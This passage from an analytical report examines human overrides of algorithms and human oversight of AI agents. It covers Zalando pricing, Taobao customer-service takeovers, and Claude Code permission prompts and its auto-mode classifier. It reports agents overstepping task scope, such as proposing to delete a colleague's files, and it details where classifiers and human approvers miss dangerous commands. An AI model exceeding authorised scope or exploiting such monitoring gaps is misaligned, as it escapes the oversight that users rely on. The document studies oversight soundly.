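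New products have little sales history, so the tool had little data on them, but the merchants could learn about demand from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the original manufacturer. Suppliers therefore see early demand for a part well before an independent retailer does. In interviews, the merchants said they often talked with suppliers about what was selling. Those conversations would have added little for a part with ten years of sales data.

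Abolishing the veto, which the average of −5.77% would have justified, would have lost the gain on growth-stage products. A rule allowing vetoes only on those products would have kept the gain, but the firm would need to know in advance where its staff have an advantage, and the retailer learned this only from a year-long trial. The limit in the vending experiment requires less knowledge from the firm but relies on workers to recognise their own advantage. Overriding the system helped with growth-stage products in both experiments, which makes it less likely that either result was due to chance.

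In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants intervened earlier in the process, by changing the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to decide what to stock. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that profitability was on average 4.92% higher than with automation alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to its web appendix. The benefit depended on a product's margin, its stage and the size of its supplier.

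People with private information may use it better by changing the forecast than by vetoing or overriding the decision. A merchant who has heard that a part is selling well knows something about demand, but not necessarily what it implies for shelf space in 2,000 stores, which the algorithm can calculate. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes a study of surgery times that similarly recommends feeding people's adjustments into the prediction algorithm. That study concludes that people can improve the result even when their own predictions are less accurate. Still, the car-parts experiments were separate trials with different tasks, so the change from −5.77% to +4.92% does not measure the benefit of changing inputs instead of decisions. Kesavan and colleagues also found that a better forecast does not necessarily mean a better profit, so a firm could misjudge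 its merchants by scoring them on forecast accuracy.

### Zalando: sorting good overrides from bad in advance

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, software sets a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country, and category managers can override it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on these overrides. The managers are fashion specialists who may notice a fading trend before it appears in the sales data. But they set one discount for a product across all countries, while the algorithm sets a different one for each country. Overrides can only lower prices. They affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

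Before the experiments, the researchers ranked overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the algorithm's price and the manager's, which the company could already compute. The first experiment covered only the lower half of this ranking, to limit the commercial risk. It included 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. In the treatment group, Zalando blocked the managers' discounts without telling them, so the managers could not change their behaviour in response. The researchers randomised clusters of related products instead of individual products, to keep similar products from competing across the two groups.

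The second experiment ran for 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked every override in the treatment group. Managers had won approval for discounts on about 7% of the product-country pairs. The table gives the effect of blocking, so a positive number for profit means the managers' discounts had been reducing profit.

| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Prices | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
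|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: the lower half of the ranking | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all overrides | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: the lower half only | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: the upper half only | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% gain was moderate in money terms. The percentage was so large because the products in the first experiment earned very little with the managers' discounts in place, and one part of them would have made a loss. Across Zalando's whole range in the second experiment, blocking every override changed profit by −3.6%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

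Some overrides were valuable despite that near-zero average. Blocking those in the upper half of the ranking cut profit on the affected products by about a third. The second experiment gives weaker evidence that the lower half did harm, because the 11% gain has a standard error of 10 points, but its direction agrees with the much clearer result of the first. Huelden and colleagues conclude that the company should accept some overrides and block others, and that the predicted margin could separate them.

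Such a filter can block useful overrides, because the predicted margin relies on the algorithm's own demand forecast, and a manager's private information is valuable exactly when that forecast is wrong. Suppose a style of boot has just gone out of fashion. The forecast, based on last month's sales, still shows strong demand at full price, so the manager's discount is predicted to lower the margin and the filter blocks it. The ranking worked on average at Zalando, perhaps because managers' most common mistake was setting a single discount for countries with very different demand, which a forecast can detect. In the first experiment, prices varied more between countries once the overrides were gone.

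Both trials were also short. A discount that loses money this week may leave fewer unsold coats at the end of the season, but two weeks of data would show only the loss. The managers said in interviews that they sometimes lowered prices to correct overstocking.

### When two overrides are not enough

Limiting overrides suits vending machines because each error loses a few sales or leaves a few surplus cans, and a worker can correct the quantity next time. There are also many similar decisions, so a missed correction in one machine has little effect on the total.

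The condition for a useful veto can show how far this carries over to agents. Let π be the chance that an action the operator wants to block really is wrong. As before, L is the loss from a wrong action, B the cost of blocking a right one and r the share of the loss that a veto can still avoid. Taking away that veto saves money on average only if

π < B / (B + r·L)

When both mistakes cost the same and r is 1, the right-hand side is 50%, so the firm benefits from losing any veto that is more likely wrong than right. In the refund example, a wrong email costs 1,000 and a delayed one costs 20, so the figure falls to about 2%. The attentive operator there was right in roughly one veto out of four. That would be a poor record for restocking vending machines, but a firm sending refund emails should keep all of those vetoes unless it can identify a group of them that is almost always mistaken.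 If a wrong email costs 100,000, the figure is 0.02%, and almost any honest suspicion is strong enough to act on.

A fixed budget can also run out. Suppose an operator spots every wrong email and never blocks a correct one, but may use only two vetoes a day. The agent sends 1,000 emails a day and gets one in 500 wrong, so two vetoes are enough for an average day. But if errors occur independently, more than two emails are wrong on about a third of days. Across all days, an average of 0.54 emails a day go out that the operator knows are wrong, at an expected daily cost of about 540. The limit has no offsetting benefit, because this operator makes no false vetoes for it to prevent.

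Operators who expect a few overrides to bring far larger gains than the rest will save some for later, and in the model of Pokharel and colleagues this is the right response. With 20 decisions, five overrides and heavy-tailed gains, the ideal person keeps most of the overrides until near the end and lets small errors through in the meantime. Even so, the overrides may run out before the worst case arrives, after which the standard rule decides every case. The paper suggests that people should be this patient in intensive-care triage, though a hospital would be unwise to limit overrides there at all.

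A firm could keep the benefit of a limit by applying it only to actions whose worst outcome is tolerable. The two-per-machine rule already did this, since it restricted reductions in stock and nothing more drastic. In the refund example, the firm might let an operator reword only a few of the agent's routine replies each day, but stop any email that promises money or contains customer data. The limit could also change with experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers use an agent's demonstrated performance, not a fixed setting, to decide when to relax approval requirements. A firm could likewise give more overrides to operators whose past overrides turned out well.

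## Customer service at Alibaba: what triggers a human takeover, and when

The vending workers and merchants could change a decision before it took effect, but an AI agent's messages in a customer service chat reach the customer at once. A person who takes over the chat has to continue from whatever the agent has already said. In August 2024, a field experiment on Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, recorded what happened when different triggers brought a person into such chats. Wang and colleagues published the results in May 2026.

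The agent in the experiment dates from 2024. Caixin Global's *E-Commerce Giants Step Up AI Rollouts to Boost Sales* (2025) reports that the AI customer service system at Alibaba's Taobao handled 300 million interactions during one shopping event. A newer agent would probably reach its technical limits less often than the one in the experiment, but how people respond when they take over from a failing agent has probably changed less.

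### How the workers supervised the agent

Taobao first deployed the agent in May 2024, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. A large language model inferred the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions and applied the platform's standard procedures. It handled only chats that the system had classed as suitable, or "AI-eligible". More than half of these were about payments.

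The experiment randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent and 345 to a control group without it. It lasted 17 days, and the data contain 680,676 chats from those days and the two weeks before. Only 5.8% of all chats were suitable for the agent, so each supervisor oversaw about 38 of its chats during the experiment. Workers in both groups handled the rest themselves, and the control group also handled the suitable ones.

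The agent neither asked for approval nor gave the worker a countdown. Workers followed its chats on a dedicated screen, and they had about three chats open at a time, counting the ones they supervised. Their one power was a takeover, after which they had to finish the chat. Three triggers could start one:

- An algorithm detected that the customer's request had moved beyond what the agent could handle (a technical escalation).
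- Another algorithm detected frustration, or doubts about the service (an emotional escalation).
- The worker decided to step in before either algorithm reacted.

### Faster chats and lower ratings

Wang and colleagues report that the agent shortened AI-eligible chats by 16.8% and lowered their customer ratings by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. These are the study's most reliable results, because workers were randomly assigned to have the agent or not, and the platform determined which chats were eligible in the same way for both groups.

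Repeat contacts, in which a customer came back about the same issue within seven days, showed no clear change. They rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to +5.2. Analysing the data by hour instead of by day gave a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The agent may therefore have resolved slightly fewer problems, though any such effect was small compared with the 43% of all chats that led to a repeat contact.

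Supervisors also did a little better on the chats they still handled alone. These chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.091 points, with no change in repeat contacts. Supervisors switched away from each of these chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other chats in the meantime, although they had no fewer chats open than the control group. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent let supervisors give more attention to the cases that needed a person.

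This small gain applied to 94% of chats and the large loss to 6%. Weighted by those shares, the gain adds about 0.086 points to the average rating and the loss subtracts about 0.024. The researchers' own estimate for all chats was a rise of 0.055 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. If both effects stayed the same as Taobao gave the agent more chats, they would cancel out once the agent handled about 18% of all chats. A firm that looked only at its overall average could miss the harm to the customers the agent served.

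### What followed each trigger

To compare the triggers, the researchers paired 11,069 supervised chats with similar ones that control workers had handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on about a dozen characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's past record, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message.

Their published duration figures need a correction. They are coefficients from an analysis of the logarithm of duration, reported directly as percentages. That is accurate enough for small effects, but the exact change for a coefficient b is e^b − 1. The published falls of 64.6% and, overall, 16.8% should therefore be about 48% and 15.5%.

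| What started the takeover | Share of supervised chats | Duration, as published | Duration, corrected | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm detected a technical limit | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Algorithm detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
| Worker's own judgement | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
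| No takeover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.858 |

After a technical escalation, workers restored the chat to the standard of one handled entirely by a person, but it took longer. After an emotional escalation, the chat took 50% longer, the customer was more likely to contact support again, and the rating was almost a full point lower. When workers stepped in on their own judgement, the rating fell by less and repeat contacts may have declined.

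Customers rated the chats in the last row nearly as low as those in which the algorithm had detected frustration, even though nothing seemed to go wrong in them. Multiplying each group's fall in rating by its share of chats gives a total of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison. Roughly two-thirds of that total comes from chats that nobody took over, and less than a fifth from emotional escalations. Better human takeovers would therefore have reversed only a small part of the fall in ratings.

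Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings in unescalated chats to the agent's style of communication, because its customers came back no more often than others. But text from a language model does not always lower ratings. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Alibaba experiment with a form of prior approval, in which a model drafted a diagnosis and a solution, and the worker could send, edit or ignore the draft. Access to the drafts raised ratings by 0.042 points and left repeat contacts unchanged. Workers used a draft in only about a fifth of chats, and using one raised ratings by an estimated 0.184 points.

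The two experiments covered different kinds of chats and different workers, so the gap between +0.184 and −0.412 does not measure the benefit of approving messages before they are sent. Prior approval also had drawbacks for the fifth of workers with the best earlier ratings. The drafts lowered their ratings and led to more repeat contacts, apparently because these workers spent longer away from the chat.

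Customers may also dislike having to get past a machine before they reach a person. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), which calls this gatekeeper aversion, found in online experiments that people chose a chatbot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to minimise their expected time. According to Ni and colleagues, Taobao customers already had to try an ordinary chatbot before they could reach human support. If that was still true in August, the agent was a second machine they met when they expected a person.

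### Does a late takeover discourage the worker?

The researchers trace the poor results of emotional escalations to timing. The frustration algorithm tended to react late in a chat, when the customer was already very unhappy, whereas technical escalations and the workers' own takeovers came much earlier. They think workers who took over late put less effort into the conversation because it looked beyond repair. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, compares this in an article from the Tuck School of Business to learned helplessness, the passivity that comes from believing one's actions make no difference.

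The researchers measured effort by counting what workers did after taking over. They also had a language model rate the workers' messages for empathy, active information-seeking, quality of solutions, and initiative, such as following up without being asked.

| After the takeover | Technical limit | Frustration | Worker's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay before a reply (seconds) | 20.0 | 21.0 | 18.7 |
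| Rounds of conversation with the worker | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Worker's share of all rounds | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Empathy (1–3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| Looking for information (1–3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Quality of solution (1–3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |

The groups differ most in the worker's share of all rounds, but a low share is poor evidence of low effort, because the share falls whenever the agent has talked for longer, even if the worker does the same amount. Dividing the average number of worker rounds by the average share suggests that the agent had handled nearly seven rounds before an emotional escalation, about three before a technical one, and between three and four before a worker stepped in unprompted. The share is therefore evidence that emotional escalations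 came late, but workers contributed nearly the same number of rounds in each group.

Reply times also differed little, and they might be longer with frustrated customers simply because angry messages are harder to answer. In *Cognitive and emotional load influence response time of service agents*, Rafaeli, Altman and Yom-Tov analysed 145,995 service chats and found that customers' emotions lengthened response times. Wang and colleagues argue that careful deliberation does not explain the slower replies because they did not contain more text, but a worker could also spend the time finding a short, tactful answer.

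Workers sent about a tenth fewer messages, offered weaker solutions and took the initiative less often. These are more convincing signs of lower effort, but they too have other possible causes. A worker who arrives in the eighth round may find that the agent has already asked the obvious questions, leaving less to find out. An angry customer may leave before the worker can propose anything.

The scoring method could also widen the gap. The researchers instructed the language model to give very short chats and heavily templated replies lower scores when they contained too little evidence, so having fewer messages could by itself lower the scores for solutions and initiative. Two research assistants checked 500 chats for each measure, and their scores mostly matched the model's, but they followed the same scoring rules, so the match does not rule out this effect.

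Workers may well have tried less hard after emotional escalations. But a tenth fewer messages and somewhat weaker solutions probably don't explain most of the nearly one-point fall in ratings. Taking over late could have done much of the harm directly, by reducing the share of the loss that anyone could still prevent.

Another possibility is that customers did not believe a person had taken over. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises an experiment by Zhang and Narayandas with 138 service workers and more than 250,000 conversations. After a chatbot had failed, customers who got very quick replies from a person suspected they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood. Taobao's frustration algorithm reacted to doubts about the service as well as to anger, so its chats may have included many such customers. If so, a worker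 who tried harder but was just as anonymous would not have helped much.

### Were the late chats harder to begin with?

The experiment randomized which workers supervised the agent, but not which chats escalated or why. An emotional escalation happened only after a customer had become unhappy, and some of those customers would have become unhappy even if a person had handled the chat. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn against dividing an experiment's data this way, by something that happened after treatment began.

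A made-up case shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose one customer in ten wants a refund the rules forbid and gives a rating of 1.5 whoever serves them, while everyone else gives 4. All the chats open with the same polite question, so matching on the first message cannot separate the two groups. The frustration algorithm picks out the customers who want the forbidden refund, and their ratings average 1.5. Their matched chats in the control group contain the usual mix of customers and average 3.75. The comparison shows a fall of 2.25 points, although neither the agent nor the late takeover lowered anyone's rating.

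The researchers carefully matched Taobao chats using only what was known at the start, and the paired chats looked alike on nearly everything they checked. The matching could not account for frustration that came later, so the true effect of a late takeover on ratings is probably smaller than 0.928 points, though the data are not enough to estimate how much smaller.

The same problem probably biases the results for unescalated chats in the other direction. Neither the algorithm nor the worker triggered a takeover in these chats, so they should include a disproportionate number of easy customers. That should favour the agent in a comparison with ordinary human chats, yet the ratings were 0.858 points lower. The fall in ratings for these chats is therefore more credible than the fall after emotional escalations.

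The comparison between the frustration algorithm and the workers' own judgement is also less certain than the table suggests. The gap in ratings is 0.40 points with a standard error of about 0.26, if the two groups are treated as independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap in repeat contacts is 9.2 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still reflect which chats the workers chose. They could have stepped in where they saw an easy solution and left the hopeless cases until the algorithm reacted.

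Timing also does not explain why ratings fell after workers' own takeovers but not after technical escalations. Both came early, and the workers' effort afterwards was similar. The researchers read some of the chats that workers had chosen to take over and concluded that they had stepped in for both technical and emotional reasons. Some of these customers were therefore probably already annoyed, and the early takeover did not fully undo that.

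A direct test would randomise the trigger. Taobao could set the frustration algorithm to react to mild annoyance in a random half of chats and to strong annoyance in the other half, then compare outcomes across all the chats in each half, including those that never escalated. A difference would be due to the earlier trigger rather than to the kind of customer who set it off.

### Missing ratings and pay by volume

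Customers rated only 17% of all chats. This could bias the comparison between chats with and without the agent if the agent affected how likely satisfied or dissatisfied customers were to leave a rating. For example, if 30% of customers are unhappy and give a 1, the rest give a 5, and all are equally likely to respond, the average rating is 3.8. If the agent's customers are just as happy, but the unhappy ones are twice as likely to respond as the others, the average drops to about 3.15.

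Wang and colleagues report similar response rates for supervisors and control workers, but most of both groups' chats never involved the agent, so the overall figures could hide a difference in the chats that did. There is some sign of this, as customers rated 23% of the chats in the comparison for emotional escalations, counting both the supervised chats and their matches, but only 15% to 17% in the other three comparisons. The platform recorded repeat contacts for every chat, so the six-point rise in repeat contacts after emotional escalations is better evidence of harm than the rating is, although the problem of harder chats applies to both.

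The workers' pay depended on how many of these chats they handled, which gave them another reason to put in less effort. A worker who expects a bad rating whatever happens can earn more by closing the chat and taking the next one, even if they don't feel helpless. This incentive applied after every kind of takeover, so it explains the difference between them only if workers thought frustrated customers would take more time or be harder to win over. Paying workers for successful rescues would address the incentive, while triggering the takeover earlier would address the belief that the chat is lost.

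### How early should the trigger be?

*Time to Transfer* (2020) developed a way to predict when a chatbot should hand over to a person, and it counts a slightly early handover as acceptable rather than as a complete mistake. The Taobao results support this. An unnecessary takeover takes up a worker's time, but it would be unlikely to annoy the customer, since customers gave poor ratings to the chats that the agent finished alone.

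The corrected durations allow a rough estimate of how much time an earlier trigger would save or add. Chats with an emotional escalation lasted about 1.5 times as long as comparable human chats, those that workers took over early on their own initiative about 1.1 times as long, and unescalated chats about half as long. If an earlier trigger had made all 954 emotional escalations as short as the workers' own takeovers, it would have saved the time of about 390 human chats. Each needless takeover of a chat that the agent would have finished adds a little under 0.6 of the time of a human chat. The trigger could therefore have fired needlessly about 670 times, or on 17% of the unescalated chats, before total chat time increased.

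That estimate is biased towards the earlier trigger. It assumes that an early takeover could have helped every frustrated customer, and it counts the length of the chat instead of the worker's labour. A worker can attend to someone else while the AI agent is talking, so a needless takeover uses more of the worker's time than the difference in length suggests.

Taobao could also rely more on workers to notice trouble, as they did in 12.3% of the chats. Wang and colleagues discuss giving this job to specialists who only supervise the agent. Specialists might spot frustration sooner, but they would deal with unhappy customers all day and could lose touch with ordinary service work. Lu suggests that they would need extra training, incentives and recognition. The experiment tested only the mixed role, in which the same people supervised the agent and served customers. That arrangement produced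 a small improvement in their other chats, which a firm might lose if it moved supervision to specialists.

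## Permission prompts in Claude Code: what repeated approval does to attention

Taobao's workers joined a chat when an algorithm called them or when they chose to. Under prior approval, a coding agent instead asks the programmer for permission before almost every action that could change something. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* calls this design Manual mode. The agent can read files freely, but it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

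When a programmer asks the agent to repair a failing test, it may read the code, then ask permission to run the test, edit a file, install a missing package and run the test again. The programmer can approve or reject each request, and for some commands can also tell the agent not to ask again. Nearly all these requests are harmless. The dangerous ones may not look different, because prompts show the command and not its effects, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out.

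### From every action to repeated blocks

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default with "auto mode" for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead.

Many actions never reach the classifier. The user's own rules settle some, and the agent can read files and edit most files in the project folder without a check. The classifier judges the rest, mainly commands and network access, in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about any action the first flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the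 agent's explanations, so that these cannot lead it to a bad decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code prompts the person again. Auto mode resumes once the person approves the prompted action. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks.

The new trigger changes which actions the operator judges. In Manual mode, the operator sees nearly everything, including the few dangerous commands. In auto mode, the operator is prompted only about actions the classifier has repeatedly blocked, so a dangerous command that it wrongly allows runs unseen. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. An operator who knows this has good reason to expect a false alarm and may approve a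 dangerous action that the classifier correctly blocked.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change mainly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor had them work on coding tasks in a test environment, where they approved or rejected the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

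The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Given the same commands, the classifier blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person and the classifier together would have had a catch rate of 89.6%, compared with 13.6% for the person alone and 89.0% for the classifier alone. Adding the person to the classifier would have caught only 6 more cases.

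That gain is smaller than expected from the testers' overall catch rate. If people and the classifier made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught 6, or about 5%. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

If we assume for illustration that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an operator who reviews every command the classifier allows would catch a dangerous one it missed roughly once in every 175,000 commands. At five seconds per prompt, that is about 240 hours of reviewing. The extra check would be worthwhile only if the average dangerous command did more damage than 240 hours of work are worth, and any harmless commands the operator blocked would raise that threshold.

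### Worn-down attention or unread prompts?

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like habituation, because people adjusting sensibly to a long run of harmless requests should change their decisions mostly in doubtful cases. A clearly dangerous command is strong evidence of a fault even after many harmless ones, so testers who approved one late in a session had probably stopped reading closely.

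Some of the decline could be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were less careful to begin with. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they see more of them. If they made up a larger share of the testers who saw the dangerous command late, the late catch rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had changed. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would not fully solve this, because only some testers would reach the later prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose the moment or how many testers were in the late group.

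Habituation within a session also explains only a small part of the failure. Early in a session, only 17% of testers blocked the dangerous command. If all 1,053 testers had blocked it at that rate, about 179 would have stopped it instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Testers may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, cared little about a test environment, or not understood the command.

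Figures from real use are consistent with a general habit, but they are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; the figure in its earlier engineering post was 93%. A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with users' response to plans for a whole task, which they reject 39% of the time. Records of real coding sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026) also indicate that users often interrupt as the agent moves from planning to execution. People evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge. But rejecting a plan often means asking for a better one. The option in Claude Code reads "No, keep planning", and the user can then say what to change. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user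 wanted, so the gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates doesn't measure attention alone.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not reliably bring the same care to its permission prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

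The survey relies on developers' own accounts of their behaviour and cannot establish causes, but the answers suggest that warning people about dangerous commands would not be enough. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

Based on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 more, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn designers in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may come from fatigue rather than a settled preference. A product that learns from a user's approvals which actions to stop asking about could therefore turn approvals given out of fatigue into permanent permission.

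### Does the comparison hold outside the test?

Anthropic studied its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions let the agent do more work. The outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against biased measurement. But the published account does not list the dangerous commands, so readers cannot check how closely they matched the categories the classifier is already instructed to block.

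The setting could have biased the testers' results in either direction. They were not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful than a programmer whose database is at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The swapped command might also have been easy to notice because it had nothing to do with the task, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like reasonable next steps.

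Both catch rates should also be read alongside false veto rates, which the announcement doesn't give. Anthropic's engineering post reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and that the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. Users reject 3% of prompts, and since nearly all commands are harmless, they can't be wrongly blocking much more than 3% of the harmless ones.

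The comparison still holds with these figures. The invented costs in the refund example were 1,000 for a wrong action, 20 for blocking a right one and 1 for a person's check. At those costs, if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a person with the testers' catch rate and a 3% false veto rate loses about 1.5 per check, and would still lose about 0.9 with no false vetoes. A classifier that catches 83% of dangerous commands and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones gains about 0.75 per command, before the cost of running it.

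The 83% comes from the same post and is lower than the 89% in the tester study. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so people had stopped some of these actions. If the classifier missed some of those, employees working on their own projects add more to the classifier than the 6 cases among the testers suggest.

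An independent test found much higher error rates when the risk came from exceeding the task's limits rather than from the command itself. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three agents on tasks whose instructions deliberately left those limits vague. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and it proposes to delete a colleague's. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 such out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 that the user had authorised, a false veto rate of 37% rather than 0.4%.

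The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, and reran the classifier on the same recorded actions. It missed 8% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67%, and blocked 2% of authorised actions, down from 42%. (The starting figures differ from the first run because the classifier does not always decide the same way twice.) Most of the errors had come from missing information, which the user often has, much as the car-parts merchants knew things about new products that the software did not. A person might therefore be better at catching overreach than the tester study implies, but Yang and colleagues did not test people on these actions.

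Anthropic's data from real sessions are inconclusive. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 for harm, using only sessions that its safety systems had flagged and that came from accounts that allowed this use of their data. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

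Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, though, and the documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where mistakes do more damage. The figures also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced 63 harmful sessions out of 100,000. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be exactly 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe.

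Some of the harm under "manual approval" could have come from commands that nobody saw, so the manual sessions may not measure human judgement. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Manual mode applies the broadest rules, while Auto mode ignores them.

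In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run in auto mode. He also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

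Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers use). The engineering post calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. A quarter of interactive sessions were starting with the checks turned off, so for many users the realistic alternative to the classifier was no review.

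The advice to review by hand makes sense when L is very large, but only if people read more closely than the testers did. They might, if such reviews are rare and concern a system they know well. Switching a whole session to Manual mode would again mix the important request in with routine ones. A rule that forces a prompt only for production commands would keep it separate.

### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

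The tester study covers single sessions, while *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed programmers over about seven months of 2025. The 400 programmers had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) written by AI agents. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews in that period.

The researchers found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical size of a pull request barely changed.

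Over the same period in the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers had changed how they treated agents' code in particular rather than becoming more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues suggest that the change could reflect well-founded trust, pressure from a growing backlog, or habituation. They favour habituation, partly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most.

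That pattern is weak evidence for habituation, because better code would produce it too. A reviewer who finds fewer faults approves more often and has less to comment on. All four main agents received updates during 2025, but the study did not measure the quality of their code, and the size of a pull request is a poor indicator of its quality. Yu and colleagues also found that approval rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, but the two increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish a cause.

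The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean a longer queue, slower reading or both. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, reviewers approved less than half the time, whereas Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts.

Despite its faults, the tester study is better than this design in one way, because everyone knew afterwards which command was dangerous. A lower catch rate therefore meant that testers had missed it more often. Planting known faults in a few pull requests would allow the same test for code review.

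### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Beyond the fatigue of repeated approvals, they argue, prolonged use of agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise those agents.

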